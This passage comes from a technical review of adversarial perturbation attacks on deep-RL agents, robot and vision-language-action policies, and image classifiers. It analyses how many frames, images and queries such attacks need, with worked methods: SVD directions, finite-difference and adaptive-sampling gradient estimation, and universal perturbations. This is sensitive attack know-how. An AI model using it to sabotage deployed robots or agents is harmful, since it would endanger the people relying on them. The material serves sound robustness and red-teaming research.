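Atari games are repetitive, so a small sample represents them better. The background stays the same, and Tekgul and Marchal point out that episodes of the same game differ little. They suspected that the averaged-gradient attack depends on this similarity, so they tried it on an ImageNet classifier. ImageNet is a collection of photographs of many kinds of objects, and neighbouring photographs in it are no more alike than any other two.

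The averaged gradient changed the classifier's answer for at most 30% of the photographs. The iterative method had a fooling rate of 78%, a figure quoted from Moosavi Dezfooli's work. The perturbation budget was 10, or about 4% of the largest pixel values (around 250), which is four times the relative budget that ruined the performance of most of the Atari agents.

The result fits their suspicion. If all the frames look alike, their gradients are similar, and averaging a few removes the small differences. If the images are unrelated, their gradients may point in very different directions, and much of each one cancels in the average. The iterative method works better on unrelated images because it returns to those for which the current perturbation does not change the network's output.

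However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of image similarity, because the two methods use samples differently and the figures come from separate experiments that may have used different numbers of images. A fooling rate also measures something different from a game score, since a perturbation that changed only 30% of a driver's decisions might still cause a crash. A more direct test would apply the averaged-gradient attack to the same victim twice, once with 60 consecutive frames and once with 60 frames from unrelated scenes.

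### What a frame count leaves out

In the TORCS and Enduro experiments, an attacker with a larger k averages more gradients, but also sees a later part of the episode and starts the attack later, so the results do not isolate the effect of sample size on attack strength. To separate these effects, a researcher could start every attack at frame 160 and compute the perturbation from the preceding 10, 60 or 160 frames.

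All k frames come from one trajectory, so the effective sample size is smaller than k, and adding frames can't average out a feature of the whole episode, such as the track. Such features aren't a problem in the studies of opening frames, which attack the same episode that supplied the frames, but they are for an attacker who wants to reuse δ in other episodes.

The frames also come from undisturbed play, so these experiments can't show whether an attacker would gain from collecting new runs under attack. Any benefit may be hard to detect in Atari games because the attacked agent keeps returning to situations that resemble the recording. In Pong, for example, the game serves a new ball after the victim misses, and the screen soon looks as it did before. A navigating robot that takes a wrong turn may not return to situations like those in its recording.

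### Policies that learned from demonstrations

Many robots learn by *behavior cloning*, in which a policy learns to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. An attacker who has these demonstrations can use them as a sample, often without running the robot, and look for one δ that moves the policy's actions as far as possible from the demonstrated ones.

Kalra and colleagues did this for three robot-arm tasks from the Robomimic benchmark: lifting a cube, moving a can into a bin, and fitting a square nut over a rod. At each step, their attacker sums the gradients over the whole dataset of demonstrations, so there is no noise from drawing small batches. It then moves every pixel of δ by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the sum. The attacker repeats this many times, keeping δ within a budget of 0.0625.

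They attacked policies from five algorithms. The table gives success rates before and after the attack, averaged over three seeds with 50 episodes each:

| Algorithm | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behavior cloning | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM (has a memory of past images) | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit behavior cloning (searches for the best-scoring action) | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
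| Diffusion Policy (refines a random action in steps) | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BET (a transformer) | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

The same attack on the same kind of dataset ranged from almost harmless to completely effective. Kalra and colleagues say the attack reduced success by over 90% for all algorithms on the two harder tasks, but this can't apply to implicit behavior cloning, which hardly ever succeeded on those tasks even without an attack. Its result on Lift is more informative because the policy worked reasonably well there without an attack. Under attack, it lost only seven points.

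Without a comparison of dataset sizes, we can't say whether more demonstrations would have closed that gap. They may not have, because the attack's objective and the victim policy may be what limit it. The perturbation for implicit behavior cloning is designed to raise the policy's training loss, and a higher loss does not guarantee a failed lift. Kalra and colleagues also suggest that the policy resists fixed perturbations because of how it samples actions.

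Some of the damage to the LSTM-GMM policy required no data. In a separate set of runs on Lift, random noise with the same budget left it with a success rate of 41%, with a spread of 36 points between seeds, compared with 95% for the undisturbed policy in the main experiment. Random noise did not lower the average success of vanilla behavior cloning, Diffusion Policy or VQ-BET on the same task, so nearly all the damage to those three depended on finding a good perturbation direction.

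#### A first step that more demonstrations cannot improve

Vanilla behavior cloning learns by minimising the squared difference between its action and the demonstrated one. If it learned this perfectly, it would output the average action a demonstrator would take in each state. At the start of these attacks, where δ = 0, its errors would then average zero in every state, and so would the gradient of the attack objective, the squared error, with respect to δ.

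The gradient from a finite dataset is nonzero only because of chance errors. Adding demonstrations shrinks it without making its direction more useful. The attack can still start, because the sign step moves every pixel by the same amount however small the gradient is. Once δ is nonzero, it causes errors of its own, which later steps can enlarge. A larger sample then helps identify the changes that work across many states.

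Real policies do not fit their demonstrations perfectly, so the first gradient will contain some signal. The argument still suggests that an attacker should not judge a sample by the first step alone. Several steps on a modest dataset may work better than one step on a huge one.

#### The wrong network

Kalra and colleagues also applied each perturbation to other policies trained with the same algorithm but with different parameters. On Lift, vanilla behavior cloning succeeded in 77% of these episodes, compared with 7% when attacked with the perturbation made for it. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 97%, compared with 47%. On Can, the perturbations transferred almost perfectly for both, leaving success rates of 2% for vanilla behavior cloning and 0% for Diffusion Policy.

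An attacker without the victim's parameters can therefore have plenty of data and still fail, because the perturbation may work well on the network the attacker used but poorly on the victim's. On the Can task this difference hardly mattered, so a tester can't assume in advance that such an attack will fail or that it will succeed.

### One perturbation across many tasks

The newest robot policies use large pretrained networks. *Vision-language-action models* turn camera images and a written instruction directly into actions. *World action models* also learn to predict how the scene will change, and most generate the next few video frames before acting. In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether one perturbation could control a world action model in many tasks.

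The attacker draws frames and their instructions from the victim's training data, pooling them across 10 tasks in each suite of the LIBERO benchmark or 50 tasks in RoboTwin. It searches for a perturbation δ that pushes one component of the robot's movement towards the largest value in the dataset. The l∞ budget is 4/255, or about 0.016, a quarter of the budget in the behavior-cloning study.

On LIBERO, the attack cut the success rates of three models from 94–100% to zero in all four suites. A fourth model, LingBot-VA, still succeeded in 2–11% of episodes. On RoboTwin, the success rates of six models fell from 87–94% to at most 2%. Random noise of the same size left success rates at 52% or higher on LIBERO and 85% or higher on RoboTwin.

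The attacker found a single effective direction using frames pooled from many tasks, so a separate sample for each task may be unnecessary. But the evaluation used the same tasks that supplied the training frames, so it does not show that δ would work on a task missing from the sample. Dai and colleagues did leave out tasks when selecting the neurons that carry the attack's effect, and those neurons mattered just as much in the omitted task. That suggests a shared mechanism, but they had still trained δ on frames from every task.

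The attack also beat BadWAM, a method that recomputes its perturbation for every input. Within the same budget, BadWAM left success rates of at least 57% on LIBERO and 84% on RoboTwin. BadWAM moves the action away from its normal value without choosing a direction, so the errors it causes at successive steps may partly cancel, whereas a fixed target makes them add up in the same direction. The choice of objective may therefore matter more than whether the attacker adapts to each frame.

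The main experiments vary the victim and the objective rather than the number of training frames, so they don't establish a minimum sample size. They do show that a perturbation computed from pooled training data can work extremely well.

### Varying viewpoints and instructions

*Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring the effect of the sample. It attacks an agent that navigates through scanned houses by following written instructions. The attacker changes the colours of one object, such as a sofa, to make the agent stop or go to a different place. As with a universal perturbation, the attacker must find one fixed change that works on routes and instructions outside the sample. Here the change is fixed on the object, so its effect on the image varies with the viewpoint.

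For each attack, they required at least five recorded episodes that pass the object and set aside a fifth of the available episodes for validation, so the smallest training set had four episodes. Their main dataset pairs each route with three instructions and counts each pair as an episode, so four episodes may cover only two routes.

An attack trained on a handful of episodes worked on most new ones, though it fit its training episodes too closely, as we would expect with so little data. When the attack aimed to make the robot stop at the object, the robot did so in 98% of the training episodes, 81% of the validation episodes and 76% of the test episodes. Without an attack, it stopped there at most 2% of the time. The drop from 98% to 81% probably understates the overfitting, because the attacker used the validation episodes to choose which version of the object to keep.

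Leading the robot to a chosen destination was harder. Yang and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured how often the robot ended within three metres of that destination in the test episodes. The standard settings were three viewpoints, three instructions per route, 300 optimisation steps and a budget of 0.3.

| What they varied | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
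|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoints rendered in training (1, 2, 3) | 4% | 12% | 19% |
| Instructions per route (1, 2, 3) | 13% | 18% | 19% |
| Optimisation steps (300, 600, 900) | 19% | 27% | 27% |
| Budget (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) | 16% | 19% | 22% |

The exact percentages are consistent with a total of 147 test episodes. If that is the total, the gain from one to three viewpoints is about four standard errors, but the gain from one to three instructions is only about 1.4. Extra instructions could plausibly help, since the test uses new ones, but this experiment can't establish that they do.

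Doubling the number of optimisation steps improved the result more than tripling the number of instructions did, though that gain is also only about 1.5 standard errors. The extra steps reused the same episodes, so an attacker with a poor result may need to run more steps on the existing sample before collecting a larger one.

Adding viewpoints gave the clearest improvement, probably because of their positions as well as their number. The first viewpoint shows the altered object only from where the robot first meets it. The second and third are further along the route the attacker wants the robot to take, so they show what the robot will see after the attack has begun to work. Recordings of normal behaviour would often miss these views. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether observations collected during an attack help, although the attacker places the robot on the desired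 route instead of letting the attack lead it there.

Variety in the sample may help too. Yang and colleagues found that attacks did better when the directions of approach to the object were more evenly spread across the training episodes. The evidence is weak, with p-values of 0.081 and 0.036 in two related tests, and the study did not control the spread of directions. A direct experiment would compare episodes from one direction with the same number of episodes from several directions.

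## Why attack directions are shared between states

A fixed perturbation for a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 entries to estimate, yet some attackers have found effective ones from a few frames. This is possible if the best perturbations for different states are similar, because the attacker then only has to estimate what they have in common.

Suppose the best perturbation for each state has a cosine of 0.3 with one common direction, and the perturbations are otherwise unrelated. Scaled to unit length, they have a mean of length 0.3 and a total variance of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, so the noise ratio is 0.91/0.09, or about 10. The direction accuracy formula then gives an accuracy of 0.71 for an average over 10 independent states and 0.89 for 40, regardless of the number of pixels. If the perturbations had nothing in common, their mean would be zero, and no number of states would be enough to find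 a shared direction.

### Finding common directions with singular value decomposition

Averaging fails if the perturbations lie along the same line but point in opposite directions. *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) can still find the line.

In a two-pixel image, the best perturbation might be (2, 1) for one frame and (1, 2) for another. Their squared entries sum to 10, the total *energy*. SVD first finds the direction that captures the most energy, here (1, 1)/√2, which changes both pixels equally. Each perturbation has a component of 3/√2 along it, so it captures 4.5 + 4.5 = 9, or 90% of the energy. The perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, captures the remaining 1, or 10%. The singular values are the square roots of these two energies, 3 and 1.

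Reversing the second perturbation to (−1, −2) changes the average of the two to (0.5, −0.5), which points along the weak direction. SVD still gives (1, 1)/√2 with 90% of the energy, because squaring removes the sign. An attacker can exploit this direction in both frames only by reversing δ between them, because the sign that causes a mistake in one frame prevents it in the other.

### Linear policies have few directions to attack

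In a linear policy, each action a has a weight vector w_a, and the policy takes the action with the highest score w_a · s. Adding δ to the observation changes each action's score by w_a · δ, which is the same in every state. Only differences between scores affect the choice, and k actions have at most k − 1 independent differences. With six actions, there are therefore at most five directions worth estimating, however many pixels the image has.

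Korkmaz (2021) uses this linear case in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* to show how a single direction can ruin a whole episode. If an action b is harmful in many important states, δ can point along w_b, which raises b's score in all of them. The proof assumes that the weight vectors are not too similar and that b's score is never more than a fixed amount below the best action's.

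In a deep network, the gradient of a score changes with the state, so whether states share directions has to be tested.

### Perturbations from a single state

Korkmaz ran that test with the smallest possible sample, a single state. The attacker picks the state at random from one episode, computes a perturbation that changes the victim's action there, and adds it to every state of another episode. The victims were agents trained with double DQN on six Atari games. Korkmaz chose an l2 budget at which random noise does little harm.

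The table gives the damage as a share of the largest possible loss, so 0 corresponds to the undisturbed score and 1 to the score from taking the worst action in every state. Each figure is an average over ten episodes. Most columns show results for the elastic-net method, which favours perturbations that change few pixels, and one shows results for the Carlini–Wagner method.

| Game | Recomputed for every frame | One state, same game | One state, same game (Carlini–Wagner) | One state, another game | Random noise |
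|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A fixed perturbation computed from one state with the elastic-net method did most of the possible damage in five games and about half in the sixth. In five games, it did at least as much damage as a perturbation recomputed for every frame. Korkmaz's explanation for the JamesBond result is that the fixed perturbation kept pushing the agent towards one action that stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles, while the recomputed perturbations caused a different action in every state.

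The Carlini–Wagner perturbations carried over to other states much less reliably. In JamesBond they did no more damage than noise, although they were also computed from a single state of that game. With only one state sampled, the damage therefore depended heavily on how the perturbation was computed, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the attacker needs more states.

Perturbations also carried over to other games, which a shared background can't explain. Korkmaz concludes that the agents rely on similar fragile image features in different games. Some perturbations also carried over to agents trained to resist them. One computed on an ordinary Pong agent reduced a robustly trained one to the worst possible score.

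### Reducing 600 perturbations to 32 directions

Wang and colleagues measured directly how many directions a sample of perturbations occupies. Their attack, CIVA, targets DreamerV3 agents and has two stages.

1. The attacker lets the victim play undisturbed for 200 steps and then computes a perturbation for each of 600 frames. Each one takes eight gradient steps to lower the return that the victim's critic predicts. The attacker stacks the results into a matrix with 600 rows and 12,288 columns, applies SVD and keeps the top 32 directions.
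2. In later episodes, the attacker builds the perturbation for each frame from these directions. This leaves 32 coefficients to choose instead of 12,288 pixel changes. The attacker also smooths the coefficients over time so that the perturbation doesn't flicker.

The 32 directions held over 95% of the energy. If the 600 perturbations had been unrelated random vectors, the top 32 directions would have held at most about 8%, so the concentration isn't just a result of having few frames.

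On the simulated walking task, Wang and colleagues changed parts of the attack and measured the loss of reward:

| Search space | Smoothing | Loss of reward |
|---|---|---|
| 32 directions from the critic | Yes | 26.07% |
| 32 directions from the critic | No | 26.84% |
| All pixels | No | 12.61% |
| 32 random directions | Yes | 6.90% |
| 32 directions from the victim's predictor of immediate reward | Yes | 4.84% |

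Having few directions isn't enough, since those that lower the predicted immediate reward were no better than random ones.

The unrestricted search did less than half as much damage as the search over the 32 directions, and this result is harder to interpret. The unrestricted search can produce every perturbation that the 32 directions can, so with enough steps it should lower the critic's prediction at least as far on any frame. Smoothing can't explain the gap, because the unsmoothed version of CIVA did slightly better than the smoothed one.

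One possible reason is that CIVA starts each frame's search from the previous frame's coefficients, so its eight steps build on many earlier ones. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the search over all pixels had the same advantage. Another possible reason is that the critic is a poor guide for single frames, because a low V(s) need not lead to a bad action. Directions common to hundreds of frames may leave out changes that lower V(s) on one frame without affecting behaviour.

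#### The sample size was never varied

CIVA used 600 frames of clean play, less than one 1,000-step episode, which is very little for such a strong attack. But Wang and colleagues didn't vary this number, even in their appendix. The appendix gives a rule for choosing how many directions to keep, based on their share of the energy, but no rule for how many frames to collect.

A sample of n frames can produce at most n directions, so an attacker who wants 32 directions needs at least 32 frames, and more if neighbouring frames give nearly the same perturbation. The experiment does not show whether 100 frames would have done as well as 600, or whether 6,000 would have done better.

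The 95% figure can't settle this, because it was measured on the same frames used to compute the directions. With only 32 frames, it would be 100% by construction. A better test would be to compute the directions from one episode and measure how much of the energy of another episode's perturbations they capture. The attacker could then add frames until this share stops rising. CIVA worked in new episodes of the same task, so its directions must carry over to some extent.

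### Does the latent state explain the low rank?

Wang and colleagues offer two reasons why so few directions suffice. DreamerV3 compresses each image into a *latent state*, an internal summary with far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, and the critic sees only this summary. By the chain rule, the gradient of the critic's prediction with respect to the image is

(Jacobian of the encoder)ᵀ × (gradient of the prediction with respect to the latent state).

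The Jacobian matrix describes how each latent number responds to each pixel. If the latent state has d numbers, all gradients of this form at one frame lie in a space of at most d dimensions. Wang and colleagues conclude that d limits the number of directions in the whole sample.

A d-dimensional latent state limits the gradients to d dimensions at each frame, but not across frames, because the Jacobian changes from frame to frame. Suppose an agent summarises each image by a single number, half the sum of the squared pixel values. The gradient of that number with respect to the pixels is the image itself, so 600 linearly independent images give 600 linearly independent gradients, even though the latent state has only one dimension. In general, the per-frame limit allows up to 600 × d dimensions across 600 frames. This adds no constraint, because a matrix of 600 gradients, one per row, can't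 have a rank above 600 anyway.

They also say that the 32 directions match the dimension of DreamerV3's latent state, but in DreamerV3's original design, 32 is the number of categorical variables in that state. Each variable has 32 possible values, so storing one number per possible value takes 1,024 dimensions, and a recurrent vector adds hundreds or thousands more.

The paper's figures also suggest that the match is a coincidence. The number of directions needed to hold 95% of the energy ranged from 28 to 40 across the three tasks. A task that needs 40 would contradict the paper's statement that 32 directions hold over 95% of the energy on every task. The number also depends on the threshold, and nothing about the architecture gives a reason to choose 95%.

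The second reason is more convincing. The agent's view changes slowly, so the Jacobian does too, and neighbouring frames have similar gradients. A walking robot also repeats the same movements, so later frames resemble earlier ones. If this is the main cause, the number of directions depends on how varied the episode is rather than on the size of the latent state. An attacker would then need more frames for a robot that explores many buildings than for one that walks on the spot.

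Similar images don't always share perturbations. *Just One Moment* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) perturbed single frames of video clips and then moved each perturbation to other frames. The perturbations worked well on adjacent frames for two of the three video classifiers tested, but not for the third, SlowFast, because one of its two branches reads only every fourth frame. Whether a perturbation transfers can therefore depend as much on how the network processes time as on how similar the images are.

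### How many images an attack on a classifier needs

Researchers who attack image classifiers have varied the sample size more often. Their images are independent photographs, so image counts are easier to interpret than frame counts. In their results, the number of images needed depends on the attack.

Moosavi Dezfooli attacked GoogLeNet, a classifier for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. A perturbation computed from 500 images, less than one per category, fooled the network on just over 30% of new images, and one computed from 10,000 images fooled it on 79%.

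"Universal adversarial perturbations" examined why a single perturbation can fool a classifier on many images. It computed the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each image, scaled them all to the same length and applied SVD. The singular values fell off quickly, which means the perturbations lay mostly in a low-dimensional subspace. A random mixture of the top 100 directions fooled the network on about 38% of new images, while a random perturbation of the same length fooled it on 10%. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing the subspace, without choosing a good direction within it.

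The subspace seems to contain many good directions. Moosavi Dezfooli computed five universal perturbations by going through the same images in different orders, and no two had a cosine above 0.1. If damage depended only on the cosine with one best direction, at least one of the five would have a cosine of about 0.53 or less with that direction. A low cosine between two attackers' perturbations therefore doesn't prove that either attack is weak. Direction accuracy describes the local gradient well, but at a large budget several quite different perturbations may do damage.

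#### Good results from 16 images

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) needed far fewer images in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*. Their attack looks for the fixed perturbation that most changes the output of one hidden layer, summed over a batch of images. It uses a generalised form of SVD that can handle an l∞ budget. On the VGG-19 classifier, the fooling rate was 56% with 16 images and 60% with 64, and rose to only about 63% with larger batches.

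They also ran Moosavi Dezfooli's method on 128 images and got a rate of about 20%. They estimate that it would need around 3,000 images to reach 60%, but they took the 3,000 from his graph for GoogLeNet, a different network.

Khrulkov and Oseledets used more than the 64 images to get their best result, because they compared several hidden layers by testing on 50,000 images. On VGG-19, the best of the four layers they list gave a fooling rate of 60% and the worst gave 33%. An attacker with only 64 images might not know which layer to choose.

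#### An early plateau can be a low one

*Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020) uses ordinary SVD. The attacker computes a perturbation for each image, scales each perturbation to unit length, and takes the top singular direction as the universal perturbation. On ImageNet, 64 images worked as well as 1,024, and on CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, 100 worked about as well as 10,000.

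The fooling rates were modest, though. With an l2 budget of 4% of the average image's length, the ImageNet attacks computed from 64 images fooled the networks on 9% to 13% of images. With a 14% budget, they fooled the networks on 24% to 38%. The small sample was enough to find the top singular direction, but that direction was not a very strong attack. An attacker who sees results level off at 64 images can conclude only that more images won't help this method.

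Kamath and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no images. It searches for a perturbation that strongly affects the hidden layers of the trained network. Such attacks suggest that images share attack directions partly because of the network itself, which an attacker with the parameters can examine without a sample of images.

#### A bound on the sample size

Kamath and colleagues prove how many independent images are enough to estimate the top direction. Let λ be its share of the energy, and let the second direction's share be smaller by at least γλ. If d is the number of pixel values, a sample of about

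(1/λ) · log d / ε²

images, times an unspecified constant, gives an estimate within a distance of ε/γ of the true direction, with a constant probability. Both directions have unit length, and ε is smaller than γ and stands here for the accuracy parameter, not the perturbation budget.

Image size has little effect on the required sample size, because d appears only in the logarithm. Going from 12,288 pixel values to the 150,528 of an ImageNet photograph raises the sample size by about a quarter. The strength of the common direction matters much more, since halving λ doubles the sample size.

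Suppose the top direction holds 20% of the energy and the second holds half as much, so that γ is 0.5. For a distance of 0.2, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.98, ε has to be 0.1. For ImageNet photographs, the formula then gives about 6,000 images, not counting the constant. This is far more than the 64 images that worked in practice, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is weaker than their observations.

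Part of the gap arises because the bound measures how accurately the attacker identifies the top direction, rather than how well the resulting attack works. If the top two directions are almost equally strong, γ is close to zero and the attacker needs a huge sample to tell them apart, even though either is about as good an attack. The bound also assumes independent images, so for frames from one rollout, the effective sample size should replace the number of frames. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) gives a theory of why top singular directions fool classifiers, but explicitly leaves out the error of estimating them from a sample.

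#### The missing sign

In a second theorem, Kamath and colleagues state that if λ is close to 1, a fixed perturbation along the top direction fools the classifier on nearly as many images as the separate perturbations do, though it may have to be longer than any of them. The proof has a gap, because it treats δ and −δ as if both worked on every image.

A linear classifier with two classes shows the problem. The best perturbation for each image points along the same line, towards the other class, so λ is 1. The theorem then implies that one perturbation fools the classifier on every image. But a fixed perturbation pushes all images towards the same class, so it doesn't change the answer for images already in that class. If the classes are equally common, it changes only half the answers. In general, the argument guarantees half of the theorem's rate, for whichever sign of the perturbation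 works better.

The same problem can affect a policy. If a car should steer left in one bend and right in the next, the perturbations that cause the wrong turn may point in opposite directions. SVD would return one strong common direction, but a fixed δ along it could cause the wrong turn in only one of the bends.

#### 500 images against 10,000

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, compared two sample sizes with several attacks. The plain attack takes gradient steps on small batches of images. Their own also makes slight changes to the classifier's parameters and to the images during the search, each time making the classifier more confident in its original answers. The perturbation therefore has to work under harder conditions than the original sample provides. These are the fooling rates on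 new images, with the same l∞ budget of 10/255:

| Network | Plain, 500 images | Plain, 10,000 images | New attack, 500 images | New attack, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| GoogLeNet | 55% | 86% | 88% | 93% |
| VGG-16 | 73% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| VGG-19 | 65% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| ResNet-152 | 19% | 90% | 84% | 93% |

Using twenty times as many images raised the fooling rate on ResNet-152 by 71 percentage points for the plain attack and by 9 for the new attack. On GoogLeNet and the two VGG networks, the new attack did better with 500 images than the plain attack did with 10,000.

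The plain attack may need less data than these results suggest. The standard settings were 20 passes through the sample in batches of 125. If these applied to both sample sizes, the attacker made 80 updates with 500 images and 1,600 with 10,000, so some of the improvement could come from the extra updates. Repeating the 500-image attack with 400 passes would match the 1,600 updates and separate the effect of more updates from the effect of more images. Ying and colleagues' trajectory experiment has the same problem.

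### When a fixed perturbation is too rigid

A universal perturbation can be weaker than the best attack for two reasons. The estimated δ may be worse than the best fixed δ, which more data can correct. The best fixed δ may also be worse than a perturbation that changes from frame to frame. This second gap remains however much data is used, because the attack applies the same δ to every frame.

The DreamerV3 agent in Pong may be an example. Wang and colleagues' version of a universal attack lowered its score from 21 to 18, while CIVA lowered it to 3. The drop to 18 is a loss of 14.29%, or only 7% of the possible damage on Korkmaz's scale, where the worst score is −21. The budget was 24/255, about nine times the 0.01 at which fixed perturbations ruined simpler Pong agents.

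DreamerV3's memory of earlier images may make a constant pattern easier to ignore, but memory alone doesn't make an agent immune. On the walking task, the fixed perturbation did almost as much damage as CIVA. In Crafter, a survival game with sparse rewards, both attacks reduced the agent's performance by 29.70%. The fixed perturbation did much less damage than CIVA in only one of the three tasks.

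The figures are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues describe them as averages over five episodes, but all the Pong scores are whole numbers and all the Crafter scores end in .10. Averages of five scores would rarely all fit these patterns, so each figure may be the score from a single episode.

Even if the Pong score is typical, a fixed perturbation computed from the return might have done better there than the universal attack. The universal attack changed the victim's action probabilities as much as possible on clean recordings, without regard to the return. CIVA used the critic, so the two attacks differed in their objective as well as in their freedom to adapt.

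An attacker can check whether more trajectories would help by comparing the damage δ does on the sampled episodes with the damage it does on new ones. More trajectories should help if δ works well on the sample but poorly on new episodes, and probably won't if it works equally poorly on both.

Moosavi Dezfooli's results on VGG-19 show how to interpret this check. His perturbation fooled the network on 77.8% of the 10,000 images in the sample and 77.8% of new ones, which shows no sign of overfitting. Zhang, Xu and colleagues later reached 98% on the same network with a fixed perturbation, the same number of images and nearly the same budget. The earlier attack was therefore limited by its search procedure, which stops once it reaches a preset fooling rate, and not by the sample or the fixed form. In Pong, an attacker would likewise have to try a better objective and a longer search before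 concluding that the fixed form is the limit.

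## How many queries and rollouts are needed without gradients

An attacker with the victim's parameters can compute the effect of every pixel with a single backward pass through the network. Without them, the attacker has to try changes and measure what happens, and the number of tries depends on how much information each one provides. A query that returns the victim's score for every action takes little compute and contains no noise, while measuring an episode's return takes a whole rollout and gives only one noisy number.

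### One pixel at a time

The simplest method is *finite differences*, which takes two queries per pixel. If the attacker raises and lowers pixel i of a recorded frame s by a small amount h, and L is a loss that falls as the victim comes to favour a bad action, then

slope for pixel i ≈ [L(s + h·eᵢ) − L(s − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ is 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. The remaining error shrinks with h². The 14,112 queries for the 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 frame cover only one image plane. The driving victim that Xiao and colleagues attacked in TORCS takes 12 planes as input, so a separate gradient for each would take 169,344 queries.

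The method needs the victim to output a value for every action, not just the action it chooses. Xiao and colleagues target the action with the lowest value, convert all the values into probabilities, and define L as the negative logarithm of the target's probability. If the attacker saw only the chosen action, most one-pixel changes would not alter it, and nearly every slope would come out as zero. They consider an attacker with an executable copy of the agent or access to an online service. With a copy, the attacker can run all the queries on recorded frames, without new rollouts.

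Finite differences worked almost as well as exact gradients. When the attacker recomputed the perturbation for every frame, finite differences cut the car's score from 571 to 12, and exact gradients cut it to 6. The only real drawback of finite differences is that they need many queries.

### Searching where the gradient is large

To save queries, Xiao and colleagues estimate the slope at only some of the pixels:

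1. Pick some pixels at random and estimate their slopes by finite differences.
2. Keep the pixels whose slope is at least θ in size.
3. Estimate the slopes of their neighbours, skipping any pixel already tried.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, and treat every untried pixel as having a slope of zero.

The table shows the results in TORCS at a budget of 0.05. The fixed perturbation comes from 12 selected frames, and the share of pixels can be calculated from the query counts.

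| Iterations | Queries per frame | Pixels tried | Score, recomputed for every frame | Score, fixed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,233 | 9% | 221 | 492 |
| 20 | 2,042 | 14% | 90 | 483 |
| 40 | 3,513 | 25% | 43 | 334 |
| 100 | 5,926 | 42% | – | 29 |
| All pixels | 14,112 | 100% | 12 | 30 |

At a budget of 0.10, the query counts span almost the same range, from 1,234 to 6,093. The smallest counts are of little use to someone who wants a fixed perturbation, because it became strong only at 100 iterations, so the real saving is a little over half rather than nine tenths.

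One likely reason a fixed perturbation needs more queries per frame is that the searches try different pixels in different frames. If each search covers 9% of the pixels, then across 12 frames the average pixel gets an estimate from only one frame. At 25% it gets three, and at 42% it gets five. The scores are consistent with this explanation, since a fixed perturbation from two complete frames also left the car with most of its points. Doubling the budget to 0.10 helped much less than adding queries, lowering the ten-iteration score only from 492 to 433.

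The search relies on large slopes lying next to each other. Xiao and colleagues prove that it finds large slopes more efficiently than random sampling if two conditions hold. Neighbouring slopes must differ by no more than a fixed amount, and the neighbours of a pixel whose slope is only moderately above θ must be less likely than a random pixel to have small slopes. The second condition is easy to meet. If 10% of all pixels have large slopes, only slightly more than 10% of the neighbours of pixels with moderately large slopes need to have them. But the proof doesn't give the size of the saving, and it assumes that these proportions stay the same throughout the search. Their illustration of clustered slopes uses an image classifier and a single photograph, not a policy.

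They also bound the total error, summed over all pixels, by

S·C·h² + (d − S)·θ

where S is the number of pixels with large slopes, d is the number of all pixels and C is a constant that depends on how sharply L curves. The first term is the error of the finite differences, and the second covers the pixels the search ignores. The bound assumes that the search found every large slope, which nothing guarantees. By their definition a pixel's neighbour is simply the next one in the list, so a search that starts in the middle of a cluster would miss the part before it.

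Even when the assumption holds, the bound can be loose. If 1,000 of the 7,056 pixels have large slopes, the bound allows an error of at least 6,056θ, while the large slopes may add up to as little as 1,000θ. The experiments support the method much better than the theorem does.

### The total for a fixed perturbation

A fixed perturbation needs the average gradient over several frames. The totals for one 84 × 84 plane are:

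| Frames used | Queries per frame | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| All of the first 60 | 14,112 | 846,720 |
| 12 selected | 14,112 | 169,344 |
| 12 selected, adaptive sampling | about 5,900 to 6,100 | 71,000 to 73,000 |

Selecting frames saves a factor of five, and adaptive sampling saves another factor of 2.3. Ranking the 60 frames takes only one query per frame.

Even 73,000 queries may be more than necessary, because the attacker needs only the average gradient across frames, not each frame's own. In *You Only Query Once*, Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) attacked image classifiers without estimating a gradient for each image. They measure the loss on each image in a batch after adding a small step in one direction and again after subtracting it, then average the differences. They use a new batch for each direction, so they query each image only twice. They also reduce the search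 space by optimizing a small tile and repeating it across the image.

For ImageNet, the tile had 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 values. With 40,000 images (80,000 queries), the perturbation fooled four of the five networks on 64% to 77% of the images they had classified correctly, and the fifth on 46%. Finite differences would take about 301,000 queries to estimate the gradient at a single 224 × 224-pixel photograph.

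Small tiles stopped working when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer. Willmott and colleagues then needed 4 million queries and tiles of 3,072 values to reach success rates of 44% to 52%. An attacker who wants to steer a robot to a chosen place, rather than just make it fail, should probably expect a similar jump.

### When the attacker sees only returns

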